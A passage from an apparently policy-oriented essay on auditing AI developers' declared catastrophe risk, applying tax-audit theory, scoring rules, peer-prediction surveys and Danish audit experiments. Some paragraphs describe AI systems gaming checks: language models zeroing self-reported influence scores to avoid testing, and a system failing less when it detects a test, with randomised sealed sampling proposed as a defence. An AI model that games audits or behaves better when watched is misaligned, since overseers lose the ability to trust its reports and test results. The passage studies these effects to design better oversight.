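(1 − *q*) × *c* / [*s* × *q* × (*R* − *c*)],

where *q* is the share of developers with high risk, *s* is the share of developers who would lie if it paid, *c* is the cost of an audit and *R* is what the authority collects from a proven liar. Here the answer is 3.4 percent. It can't reach zero unless audits are free or the fine is infinite, so without a binding commitment some lying always remains.

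In the model, if audits cost $30 million instead of $10 million, the authority still audits 30 percent of low declarations, but the share of high-risk developers who lie rises to 11.1 percent, because audits must now recover more to be worth doing. If previously honest developers become willing to lie, the total amount of lying doesn't change, since each willing developer lies less often. If only 3 developers in 100 had a high risk, the authority wouldn't audit at all, because even if all three lied, an average audit would recover $9 million and cost $10 million. This last case is worrying for AI, where dangerous systems may be rare and their developers could then lie without being audited.

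Graetz and colleagues assume that the tax authority wants to maximise revenue after costs. An AI safety agency would presumably value accurate declarations for their own sake and might keep auditing at a loss. But it would depend on a legislature for funding, and legislators might reasonably ask why they were paying for audits that never found anything.

The usual answer is to take the audit decision away from the authority. A law can require audits every year, as Illinois's frontier AI law does. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can achieve as much as if its promises were fully binding by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends in a simple way on publicly observable totals. Promising to meet the same totals while keeping control of audit policy doesn't work as well. The design of the manager's pay matters, because an auditor who earned a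 share of the penalties would have the same reason as the authority to stop checking once declarations became honest. Developers could also pay for their audits in advance, so that cancelling one would save the authority no money.

### Setting a different rate for each declaration

A developer with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 could declare any of many lower figures. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to spread audits across the possible declarations. Their main example is a benefits programme that pays only people with few assets, so applicants gain by claiming more than they qualify for. Declaring a low risk under a risk charge corresponds to claiming a large benefit. The authority announces an audit rate for each possible declaration, and each applicant then makes the declaration that pays best. If several pay equally well, Das and colleagues assume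 that applicants choose the one that is worst for the authority.

An audit in this model always exposes a lie. Someone who falsely makes declaration *k* gains pay(*k*) on average, less the audit rate times the penalty, pen(*k*). The cheapest policy makes every tempting lie equally profitable, at some level *u*, by setting

audit rate for *k* = [pay(*k*) − *u*] / pen(*k*).

Suppose any proven understatement costs a developer a flat $300 million, including the true-up, and the authority wants developers to gain nothing on average by lying, so *u* is zero. A developer that owes $100 million saves $50 million by declaring 1 in 2,000, so the authority audits 17 percent of those declarations. Declaring 1 in 5,000 saves $80 million and requires an audit rate of 27 percent, and declaring 1 in 10,000 saves $90 million and requires 30 percent. Shifting audits from one declaration to another would only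 move the lying to the one audited less. If the authority cut the rate for 1 in 2,000 to 10 percent, developers could gain $20 million on average by falsely declaring that risk.

An authority can also reduce audits by setting *u* above zero and accepting some lying. With *u* at $20 million, the three rates fall to 10, 20 and 23 percent. The developer whose true risk is 1 in 2,000 stays honest, because honesty already saves it $50 million compared with the highest charge, but the developer with a risk of 1 in 1,000 lies. In this model, the liars are always the developers who gain least from telling the truth, and under a risk charge those are the most dangerous ones. An authority that counted only money might accept that. To avoid it, an authority would have to put a very high value on accurate declarations from the riskiest developers.

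A small audit budget can make honest declaration break down across the whole system. Suppose there are 30 developers and the authority can afford one audit a year. If everyone declares a risk of 1 in 10,000, each has a 1 in 30 chance of a $300 million bill, which costs $10 million on average. Even a developer with a true risk of 1 in 5,000 loses nothing on average by declaring 1 in 10,000, because the lower declaration saves it $10 million. Graetz and colleagues describe the same effect when the number of audits is fixed, since each person who lies makes the authority less likely to catch the others.

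Das and colleagues prove that an authority gains nothing by seeing the declarations before it sets its audit rates, under two assumptions. First, penalties must not rise faster than payments as claims get larger. Second, each applicant must be too small to change the overall mix of reports. The second assumption is reasonable for a benefits programme with thousands of applicants but false for a handful of AI developers. If one of six developers cuts its declared risk by 90%, the change will be obvious, and an authority that can respond may well do better than one that has fixed its rates in advance.

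### Why not examine the most dangerous developers most?

Understating risk can become much cheaper than declaring it honestly if a safety regulator follows the opposite rule, as it may be inclined to, and looks hardest at the developers that declare the most risk. Suppose an examination costs a developer $20 million in staff time and delay, and proves an understatement three times in ten, with the same $300 million bill. If the authority examines everyone, the honest developer pays $100 million plus $20 million, or $120 million. A liar pays $10 million plus $20 million plus an average of $90 million, which is also $120 million. If the authority instead examines every developer that declares 1 in 1,000 but only one in ten of those that declare 1 in 10,000, the honest developer still pays $120 million, while the liar pays $21 million on average.

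Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, found this effect in a different setting. They asked AI language models to score how much each part of a question, such as a paragraph or a number, had influenced their answers. A checker could alter one part several times, see how often the answer changed, and mark the model down for any gap between its score and the result. Because the checker could test only some parts, the natural rule was to test the highest-scored parts most often. But each test is a little noisy, so even an honest score loses some marks when tested, while a part scored at zero is never tested. In their worked example, a perfectly calculating reporter therefore scores every part at zero.

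The effect was weaker across their 4,000 simulated cases, where the calculating reporter set 36.9 percent of the scores to zero and reported the rest truthfully. When the checker set aside a tenth of its tests to spread evenly regardless of score, about 98 percent of the scores were truthful. Five commercial language models mostly followed the same incentives when Zhang and colleagues showed them the payoff of each choice, but did so much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule. The language model results are little direct evidence about companies, although a company can hire people to do the calculation. The experiment also had no risk charge, so avoiding checks was enough of a reason to lower scores. Under a risk charge, companies would also save money by reporting lower scores.

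Dangerous systems will still need closer supervision than safe ones. To avoid rewarding developers who understate risk, the authority can check whether low declarations are true at least as often as it checks systems declared dangerous.

### Moving past offenders into a stricter group

Authorities can also use the results of earlier audits to decide which declarations to audit. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why many firms obey environmental rules although inspectors rarely visit and fines are small. He imagined a regulator that divides firms into an ordinary group, which it inspects rarely and fines little or nothing, and a target group, which it inspects often and fines more. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the target group, and it can return to the ordinary group by complying.

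Suppose the authority audits 10 percent of declarations in the ordinary group and collects only the missing charge when it finds an understatement. In the target group, it audits 40 percent and adds a penalty with a θ of 0.75. Half of the developers that pass an audit in the target group return to the ordinary group. Audits always detect understatements, the charge at stake is still $90 million, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

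A developer in the ordinary group will lie, because the worst that can happen is a true-up and a move to the target group. In the target group, where it spends one year in three, it tells the truth, even though the honesty condition fails there because lying would gain it $27 million a year on average. Only an honest developer can return to the ordinary group, with a 20 percent chance each year. Over the long run, being in the ordinary group is worth about $219 million more than being in the target group, so that chance is worth about $39 million, which is more than the gain from lying. The detection probability averages 20 percent across the two groups. If the authority had applied that rate to everyone with the same θ, the developer would always have lied.

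The scheme therefore produces some honesty where fines alone would produce none, but far from full honesty. It also depends on audits that reliably catch lies. If the target group's 40 percent detection rate came from auditing everyone and proving four lies in ten, a liar would pass six audits in ten and could then return to the ordinary group, as honest developers can. The better chance of returning that comes with honesty would then be worth only about $21 million a year, less than the $27 million gained by lying, so the developer would lie in both groups.

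Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's scheme on laboratory volunteers in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The volunteers' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts, and Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to people's limited ability to work out the best response. Executives of AI companies may calculate better, but they would be unwise to admit an understatement in a year when doing so could move them to a stricter group. An authority should therefore make that move depend on how serious the understatement was and whether the developer reported it first.

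### Sampling within a declaration

With five to ten developers, an authority can audit all of them. Eight audits at $10 million each would cost $80 million a year, compared with the $720 million that eight developers would keep if each evaded $90 million. The authority still has to choose which claims, models and dates to examine.

A risk estimate rests on many smaller claims, such as the results of a test for dangerous capabilities or how often a safeguard failed. Suppose a declaration rests on 200 claims and the auditors check some of them at random. Their chance of finding at least one false claim depends heavily on how many there are:

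| False claims among 200 | 20 checked | 60 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |

These are upper limits on the proof rate, since finding a false claim doesn't prove that the overall estimate was too low. The table also suggests that a developer would put the whole understatement into one or two claims that move the final figure a lot, and keep the rest accurate. Auditors should therefore always check the few claims that matter most and draw the others at random. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving safety-critical items more weight in the share of checks that doesn't depend on the report. Auditors could also use the cut-off rule to check 20 claims for most developers and 60 for any developer whose estimate was unusually low for a system of that capability.

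Auditors should also choose which versions of a model to audit from all those the developer is running, including unreleased ones. A declaration could be accurate for the public version while a more capable internal version accounted for most of the risk. To get a complete list, auditors would need records from outside the safety team, such as the log of large training runs.

A developer that knows when auditors will visit can behave well on those days. Suppose it switches off an expensive safeguard for 30 days a year. If it knows the dates of four visits in advance, the auditors will never catch it. Four surprise visits on random days would have about a 29 percent chance of catching it. Requesting the records for 20 randomly chosen past days would raise the chance to about 82 percent, provided the developer couldn't alter the records afterwards.

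Risk also changes between declarations. Ravikumar and Zhang (2010), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, study taxpayers who start with a low income, may later move to a high one and can hide the change. A developer is in a similar position if it gives its model new tools or discovers a new ability after filing the annual declaration. An annual audit could then miss most of a year of higher risk, so the authority should require developers to report large changes when they happen and add an audit after each one.

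The authority can publish the odds of each kind of check without revealing which checks it will make. Developers need to know the odds for the checks to deter them, but the draw should come after they have filed. The authority could tie the draw to something neither side controls, such as the numbers in a public lottery on a set date. Developers then couldn't prepare for particular checks, and the authority couldn't skip one without the public noticing.

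## Showing that a risk estimate was too low

Whether an audit scheme deters anyone depends heavily on the proof rate. A tax auditor can raise it by searching harder, because the painter's income is a definite sum. A risk auditor may have no such figure to find, since two careful analysts with the same files could honestly arrive at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. The auditor can still examine what the developer used to reach its estimate, and some of that is easy to check.

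### Facts, method and figure

Suppose a developer declares a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, calculated by multiplying three numbers: a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group will try to use the model for a biological attack, a 2 percent chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 20 chance that it then succeeds. The 2 percent comes from a test in which the developer's staff tried 500 times to get past the safeguards and succeeded 10 times.

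The test result is a fact that an auditor can check against the test log. If the log shows 100 successes, the safeguards fail 20 percent of the time and the same multiplication gives 1 in 1,000. The auditor might also find an omitted second test or an unreported incident. Of the errors a declaration can contain, misreporting these facts is most like hiding income, and a penalty can be fair because the developer knew the facts or could have looked them up.

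An auditor can sometimes show that a reported result is false without learning the correct one, for example if the log covers only half the attempts. Das and colleagues note that a penalty that doesn't depend on the true value works even with these weaker audits. One of their examples is China's fine of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. Under a risk charge, a flat fine would be better than a multiple of the declared charge, because with a multiple, a lower declaration would bring a smaller fine.

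Some factual errors will be honest mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce or waive penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. These safe harbours exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. Under such a rule, a developer that found a mistake in its own log would have a reason to report it before an auditor found it.

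The method is how the developer turned its facts into a risk estimate. This developer assumed that attackers get one try and do no better than its own staff. If a group could make 50 independent tries, each with a 2 percent chance of success, its chance of getting through at least once would be 64 percent, and the estimate would rise to about 1 in 315. A developer that reports its test results honestly can therefore still understate its risk thirtyfold through its assumptions.

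Nothing in the log contradicts the one-try assumption. An auditor could fault the assumption if the authority had prescribed another method, or if the developer's engineers had used another method in a document that the developer withheld. A penalty seems fair in both cases. If the rules didn't prescribe a method and the developer explained its own openly, the authority should probably just recalculate the charge, collect the difference and prescribe a method for next time.

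The figure also depends on the 1 in 10 and the 1 in 20, which are judgments. An auditor who thinks attacks are twice as likely disagrees with the developer, but that doesn't prove the developer misreported its judgment. Evidence that the developer didn't believe its own estimate can prove this, such as a higher figure in a board paper or an insurance application. A penalty for the figure alone should require evidence of that sort.

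A developer that wanted to understate its risk would then keep its facts accurate and bias its judgments downward. The authority can limit this by making some judgments itself. The chance that somebody attempts an attack is probably similar for all the leading developers, and none of them has special knowledge of it, so the authority could set one value for everyone. Each developer would declare mainly what it alone knows. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers American nuclear plants, already relies on facts it can check. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it regularly inspects the plants and bases its premiums on an engineering rating from those inspections.

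### What a record without a catastrophe can show

An authority that hoped to settle the figure by waiting would learn little from a quiet decade, even if the gap were much wider than between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. With a true risk of 1 in 100 a year and a declared risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 at the true rate, and 0.9999¹⁰ = 0.999 at the declared rate.

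Years without a catastrophe slightly favour the false figure. An auditor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47.5 percent chance after ten such years. Further quiet years would favour the false figure more, but it would take about 300 to favour it by 20 to 1. Combining the records of eight developers doesn't help much. If each had a true annual risk of 1 in 100, there would still be a 45 percent chance that none of them had a catastrophe in ten years.

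One catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, because it is 100 times as likely in any year at the higher rate. But it might not prove that the estimate was too low. An auditor who had thought there was only a 1 percent chance that this developer's risk was as high as 1 in 100 would now put that chance at about 50 percent, and would still have to show that the developer had reason to know the risk was that high.

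Frequent events provide much better evidence than rare ones, which is why supervisors compare banks' forecasts with their daily losses. In the example, an independent team could repeat the safeguard test with just 50 attempts and treat five or more successes as proof that the 2 percent estimate was too low. If the safeguards really fail 2 percent of the time, the team would wrongly accuse the developer in about 1 of 300 tests. If they fail 20 percent of the time, it would miss the error in about 2 of 100 tests. Such a test measures how often the safeguards fail, but it doesn't check the 1 in 10 or the 1 in 20.

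### Paying for an honest probability

Scoring rules offer another way to get honest estimates. A scoring rule sets a person's payment based on the probability she stated and what then happened. It is strictly proper if she earns more on average by stating the probability she believes than by stating any other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines the logarithmic rule as paying the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. This logarithm is negative for any probability below 1, so in practice the rule is a fine.

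Let *p* be the developer's true risk and *q* the risk it declares. Its average score is

*p* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*).

As *q* rises, this changes at the rate *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. With a true risk of 1 in 100, the fines are:

| Declared risk | Fine in a year without a catastrophe | Fine in a year with one | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
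| 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.092 |

A developer that understates its risk loses about 0.036 units a year on average, but understating looks better in 99 years out of 100. An executive who stays for ten years has a 90 percent chance of leaving before it goes wrong.

The fines are in units whose value the authority can choose. If a unit is worth $100 billion, the assessed harm in the earlier examples, a developer pays about $1 billion in a year without a catastrophe if it declares a risk of 1 in 100, and $10 million if it declares 1 in 10,000. These fines almost exactly equal the risk charge, which is in effect one half of a logarithmic scoring rule. The other half is the fine after a catastrophe, which would be $461 billion for the developer that honestly declares 1 in 100 and $921 billion for the one that declares 1 in 10,000. With both halves, a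 developer that cared only about its average fine would declare honestly without any audit. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this guarantee covers only people who are neutral towards risk. A cautious developer would probably overstate its risk a little to reduce the larger fine.

### What a cap does to the rule

No developer could pay $461 billion. If the company has $40 billion in assets, it loses all of them after a catastrophe whatever it declared, so an honest declaration doesn't reduce its loss. Declaring 1 in 10,000 saves it about $995 million in every year without a catastrophe, and declaring zero saves slightly more. In this example, the cap on the fine has to be at least 5.6 units, or $560 billion, for the company to do better by declaring honestly than by declaring zero. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the cap would have to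 be 7.9 units, so the cap has to be higher for a safer developer.

The authority could make the unit smaller. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) explains that multiplying every payment by the same positive number leaves a rule strictly proper. With a unit of $7.1 billion, a company that declared 1 in 100 would be fined about $33 billion after a catastrophe, which the $40 billion company could pay. If it had declared 1 in 10,000, it would lose all $40 billion, and the savings in quiet years wouldn't quite make up for the difference, so honesty would be its best choice. But an honest company would pay only about $71 million in a quiet year, or 7 percent of the risk charge. If the authority then used the honest answer to collect the other 93 percent, the company would anticipate this and understate its risk.

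Some rules limit the payment by design. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives the quadratic rule, which pays 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The payment is always between 0 and 1. With the same two rates, understating the risk lowers the expected payment by only about 0.0001 units a year, roughly 1/370 of the reduction under the logarithmic rule, so the quadratic rule hardly distinguishes a low risk from a very low one.

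Scoring rules are more useful for forecasts that an authority can check soon. Lehmann points out that the rules keep their properties even when a check is unlikely, provided that it might happen. An authority could ask each developer to forecast what an independent team will find when it tests the safeguards, then check a random selection of the forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, a developer that forecasts a 2 percent failure rate when the true rate is 20 percent loses an average of 0.30 units per attempt, which is eight times what it loses in a year by understating the catastrophe risk.

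### Trout's survey of experts

Estimates of catastrophe risk can be checked against events only too late, if at all, so Trout would score experts against one another. Their estimates would set the fee on each large training run. In return for the fee, the government would indemnify developers, who would bear strict and exclusive liability for disasters that insurers can't cover. A survey, probably yearly, would ask how likely each kind of disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms). The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey. Only developers that had taken part in the latest survey could train a new frontier model, and regular participants might get a small discount. Trout would spend the fees on safety research, and the government would top up projects that attract many contributors.

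He argues that developers could reveal what their secret evidence implies about the risk without revealing the evidence itself. The psychologist Dražen Prelec published the survey's scoring method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, in 2004. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The main part of her score is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who gave her answer and the average share that respondents predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the group chose. The answer scores +0.69 if the group predicted 25 percent and −0.41 if it predicted 75 percent. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results expects more alarm among her colleagues than other people do, so she expects "high risk" to be more common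 than the group predicts.

Trout's two remedies for the developer's conflict of interest are to pay much larger rewards and to leave the developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. How large the rewards must be depends on how much the developer's answer affects the fee. In the worked example below, an honest answer scores 0.42 points more than a false one when everyone else is honest. If the fee depended on the developer's answer alone and a false answer saved it $90 million, a point would have to be worth about $215 million. If the fee depended on the average answer of 300 respondents, including the developer, a false answer would save it only $300,000, and about $720,000 a point would be enough. But the developer has less to gain from lying in that case because its knowledge has almost no effect on the fee.

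### How many honest respondents the survey needs

Trout doesn't say how large the honest majority has to be for honesty to pay. A simple survey gives some idea. Experts say whether a model's risk is high or low, and beforehand they think both equally likely. If the risk is high, 70 percent of them will have seen worrying evidence, and if it is low, 20 percent. Now let some respondents answer "low" whatever they have seen. One worried expert knows about them, but the other respondents' predictions take no account of them. Her average scores are:

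| Share who always answer "low" | Her score if she answers "high" | Her score if she answers "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| 5% | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| 15% | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 25% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

Once more than roughly 15 percent of respondents lie, an honest respondent scores higher by lying too. This holds only if other people don't expect the lying. If everyone's predictions allow for it, honesty still scores higher, although its advantage falls from 0.42 to 0.20 points when half the respondents always answer "low".

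An authority would need more than 160 respondents to keep eight developers below 5 percent of the panel. That looks feasible, since *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts. Finding that many with no stake in the answer would be harder. Some will hold shares in AI companies or hope to work for one, and others will want higher fees because they want AI development to slow down.

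*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists further conditions for Prelec's theorem, including that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that their evidence is independent once the truth is given, and that the group is large. Experts on AI risk start from very different beliefs, and many have read the same few reports. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper that applies the method to language models, the number of respondents needed depends on those starting beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. The paper also cites Prelec's warning that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each opinion is. Trout would ban participants from running their own surveys just before the official one, but other people's published surveys would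 have the same effect. For example, anyone can read that the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030.

Respondents could also coordinate on false answers. If everyone swapped "high" and "low", the scores would be the same as if everyone had told the truth, and Lehmann cites several papers on dishonest patterns that are rewarded at least as well as honesty. In one experiment with peer prediction, a simpler relative of Prelec's method, online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false answers, while a control group paid a flat fee answered more truthfully. The workers played many rounds of a very simple game, which made it easy to manipulate, but a few developers answering the same survey every year could also learn from one another.

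Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory and that more tests are necessary. He cites work by Ray Weaver and Prelec, in which people asked what share of their earnings they would donate said 77 percent when the answer had no consequences. People who actually had to donate gave 44 percent, and a group under the truth serum said 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but Lehmann thinks most of these studies did not test the theory. The researchers usually told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring, so the results may show only that people believed them, whereas a developer's lawyers would work out the payoffs for themselves. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec left that statement out, and answers still improved as people saw their scores. In a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, the statement worked only on women and inexperienced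 participants.

Trout had changed his recommendation by December 2025. His *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours requiring a few leading developers to each buy at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. These prices probably reflect the insurers' uncertainty more than the risk, because there is virtually no loss data.

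### Rules that expect developers to game them

Several papers from 2026 study rules for AI companies that respond strategically. These rules score or license companies based on evidence that regulators can collect, such as failure rates and records of use, rather than on the probability of a catastrophe.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, adds a scoring rule to a company's declaration of how people use its AI system. Auditors test the system on the declared mix of uses, so the company gains by exaggerating the share of easy ones. A cloud platform or app store that sees the real traffic then charges a penalty under the quadratic rule. deVadoss proves that a larger penalty puts a tighter limit on how much extra failure the company can hide, and that quadrupling the penalty halves the limit. He also proves that, outside special cases, no finite penalty makes the declaration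 exactly honest. A small distortion brings a gain in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough distortion always pays. The logarithmic rule above avoids this only because the risk charge is part of the rule.

deVadoss estimated the size of the effect by simulating 500 invented cases and calculating each company's best declaration. Without a penalty, only 2.4 percent of companies declared honestly, and the auditors certified systems that failed too often about 46 percent of the time. When the penalty weight was ten times the value of a certificate, that rate fell to 0.2 percent, the same as under full honesty, although 12 percent of companies still distorted their declarations slightly.

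Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a licensing rule can keep out every company that breaks a requirement, while still attracting every company that meets it, only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. A checklist usually breaks this condition. Suppose the rules allow safeguards to fail on at most 5 percent of biology requests and 5 percent of hacking requests. One model fails on 8 percent of biology requests and no hacking requests, and another does the reverse. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, fails on 4 percent of both and passes. The average failure rates are within the limits, but an attacker who can tell which model answered can keep asking until the one that is weak on their topic does. The regulator could ban all such mixtures, which would also shut out some sound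 systems, or set its limit on a weighted average of the two rates.

The proof assumes that companies are rational and know how their own systems perform. In one experiment, a company that randomised among three forbidden systems got a licence under a rule that ignored such mixtures, but not under one that accounted for them. Another experiment used a standard set of bird photographs, on which some models classify the bird by its background. Payments for the model that relied on backgrounds never covered its entry fee, while payments for a sounder model reached the maximum. These tests show that the calculations work on small problems, but they didn't involve real companies deciding whether to enter a market.

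Tests can also understate risk when the system detects them. deVadoss considers a system that fails 6 percent of the time, above the limit of 5 percent, but fails 60 percent less often when it detects a test. If it detects every test, it passes an audit of 400 cases 74 percent of the time. He proposes choosing real requests at random and publishing a sealed record of the choice before the first request arrives, so that nobody can tell which requests count towards the audit. This lowers the pass rate to 0.2 percent. These are exact calculations for an invented system, and they assume that someone independent of the developer decides what counts as a failure.

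The auditor's independence also matters in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, a 2026 paper on audits that add random noise to protect users' privacy. The paper shows mathematically that announcing such an audit can change which harms a developer chooses to reduce, but does not fit its model to real data. It warns that an industry body with commercial ties to the developer could use the same mathematics to design audits that limit the developer's legal exposure instead of the harm.

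## What experiments and audit records show about taxpayers

The audit schemes and payment rules described so far assume that declarers work out their odds and act on them. It is hard to observe whether real people do this, because tax evasion is illegal and evaders hide it. Fonseca and Myles add in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance* that people are unlikely to answer surveys about it truthfully. Researchers have therefore paid volunteers to play tax games, worked with tax authorities that audited people at random, and followed taxpayers for years after an audit.

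### Tax games in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, students sit at separate computers. In each round, they receive an income and choose how much to declare. The computer taxes the declared amount, audits some students at random and fines any audited student who hid income. At the end, the students take home real money based on what they have kept. The researchers change the audit rate, the fine or the tax rate between rounds and compare the declarations.

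Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg started this line of research in 1978 with 15 Israeli psychology students. In some rounds the players faced a 1 in 15 chance of an audit and a fine of 15 times the income they hid. In others the chance was 1 in 3 and the fine was 3 times the hidden income. Hiding a dollar therefore cost an average of one dollar in fines under both settings, and saved only 25 or 50 cents in tax. According to Fonseca and Myles, the players declared these shares of their income:

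| Tax rate | Audit rate 1 in 15, fine 15 times | Audit rate 1 in 3, fine 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.4% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 66.4% | 56.5% |

Declaring everything would have given players the highest average winnings, yet about half hid something at the lower tax rate and about four in five did at the higher one. Rare audits with very large fines produced more honesty than frequent audits with smaller fines, as Becker's reasoning predicts for people who dislike risk. But the researchers changed the audit rate and the fine together, so the game can't show what a larger fine does by itself. In their statistical analysis, the effect of the fine was not statistically significant.

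In later games, the threat of an audit worked better when people knew how likely it was. In 1982, Spicer and Thomas ran a game with 54 Colorado students in which the fine was seven times the tax evaded and the audit rate was 5, 25 and 15 percent in successive rounds. Players who knew the exact rates evaded a smaller share of their tax when audits were more likely. Players who heard only "low", "high" or "medium" evaded less often when the rate was higher, but the share of tax they evaded showed no clear link to it. Players who heard nothing had no way to learn the odds and didn't respond to them. But vague information can still help when fines are low. In another 1982 game, with 13 law students, Friedland found that vague information about audits raised the share of income declared from 79 to 83 percent under low fines and made almost no difference under high ones.

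In the same game, players declared about 71 percent of their income when audits were unlikely and 95 percent when they were likely. Fines made a smaller difference, with players declaring 79 percent when fines were low and 86 percent when they were high. These results may not hold for audits and fines in general, because they depend on how far apart the low and high settings were and come from only 13 people. Fonseca and Myles conclude that more frequent audits and larger fines made players more honest in most of the experiments in the literature.

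These effects shrink when researchers use numbers like those in real tax systems. *Estimating the Determinants of Taxpayer Compliance With Experimental Data* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 1992) used laboratory data to estimate how people respond to taxes, penalties and audits, and confirmed some but not all of the theory's predictions. Kleven and colleagues, reviewing this work, say that realistic audit rates and penalties deterred quite little evasion in laboratory games.

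The low average cost of evasion explains much of this. The Danish tax authority audits 4.2 percent of returns. Even if every audit succeeded and carried the 75 percent American fraud penalty, each dollar of evaded tax would cost the evader an average of about 7 cents in back tax and penalties. Doubling the audit rate would raise that to about 15 cents. A participant in an experiment who sees those odds gains on average by cheating at either audit rate, so the increase gives her little reason to behave differently. Raising the penalty rate for AI developers from 0.2 to 0.75 would have the same problem if the detection probability were 10 percent, because the average cost of evading a dollar would rise only from 12 to 17.5 cents.

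The games also predict more evasion than tax authorities find in practice. Fonseca and Myles note that students have little experience of paying tax and may treat the game purely as a problem about money, whereas adults have absorbed customs and moral feelings about paying tax. Students are therefore a poor model for the house painter. They may better represent a company whose finance department compares the payoffs of different declarations, although no one in the games faces shareholders, reporters or prosecutors.

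Students' evasion also depended on how they thought their tax rate compared with other people's. In a 1980 game, Spicer and Becker taxed 57 students at the same 40 percent rate but gave them different information about the average rate. Students told that the average was 65 percent evaded 12 percent of their tax, those told the truth evaded 25 percent, and those told that it was 15 percent evaded 33 percent. An AI developer that suspects its rivals of understating their risk might likewise feel entitled to understate its own, and would also have a competitive reason to do so.

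In another game, reported in *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told some players that they would be audited and the others that they would not, before any of them made their declarations. The first group became more honest, but the second became less honest by a larger amount, so overall honesty fell. This supports the earlier suggestion that the authority should draw its audit sample only after developers have filed.

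### Random audits in Denmark

Kleven and colleagues ran a much larger test with the Danish tax authority. It covered about 42,800 people, of whom 17,764 were self-employed and the rest were employees, pensioners or unemployed. The authority examined the 2006 tax returns of a random half line by line, without warning, and audited no one in the other half, however suspicious their returns looked. The taxpayers didn't know they were in a study. The audits used 21 percent of the authority's audit resources for 2007.

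The auditors looked separately at third-party reported income and income that only the taxpayer had reported:

| Type of income | Share that auditors found hidden |
|---|---|
| All net income | 1.8% |
| Income reported by a third party | 0.3% |
| Income reported only by the taxpayer | 37% |
| Self-employment income reported by a third party | 0.9% |
| Self-employment income reported only by the taxpayer | 11.6% |

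In the 2010 working paper, self-reported income made up only about 5 percent of total income but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion found. In their 2011 article, Kleven and colleagues describe evasion as close to zero for third-party reported income and substantial for self-reported income.

The 37 percent figure probably overstates how much self-reported income people hide, because gains and losses nearly cancel out and leave a small total to divide by. Counting only positive items, auditors found 15.8 percent hidden. But auditors also miss some hidden income, which pushes the estimates down. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) multiplied the evasion found in similar audits by 3.28 to estimate the true amount, though Kleven and colleagues consider that multiplier very unreliable. Auditors probably miss hidden income most often where no outside record exists, so the true gap between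 income with and without such records may be even wider.

The figures for self-employment help rule out the explanation that self-employed people are simply less honest than employees. When a business that hired a contractor reported the payment, less than 1 percent of that income went undeclared. Gender, marital status, church membership and similar characteristics explained about 2 percent of the variation in who understated their income, while the presence and size of self-reported income explained about 17 percent. Kleven and colleagues do not claim that third-party reporting alone causes the difference, since it was not randomly assigned, but they find it implausible that other factors explain all of it.

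The year after the audits, people in the audited half raised their declared net income by 2,554 kroner more than people in the other half, about 45 percent of the average hidden amount the auditors had found. Nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. Most taxpayers knew about the audit only if the examiner contacted them, which examiners did when they expected to find something. The people who learned from the audits had therefore mostly seen them find hidden income.

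The authority then tested audit threats on the employees in both halves. About a month before the 2008 filing deadline, it sent one third of them a letter saying that it would certainly audit their next return. Another third received a letter saying that it would audit half of their group, and the rest received no letter. By then the authority had already filled in everyone's return from third-party reports, so any later change came from the taxpayer.

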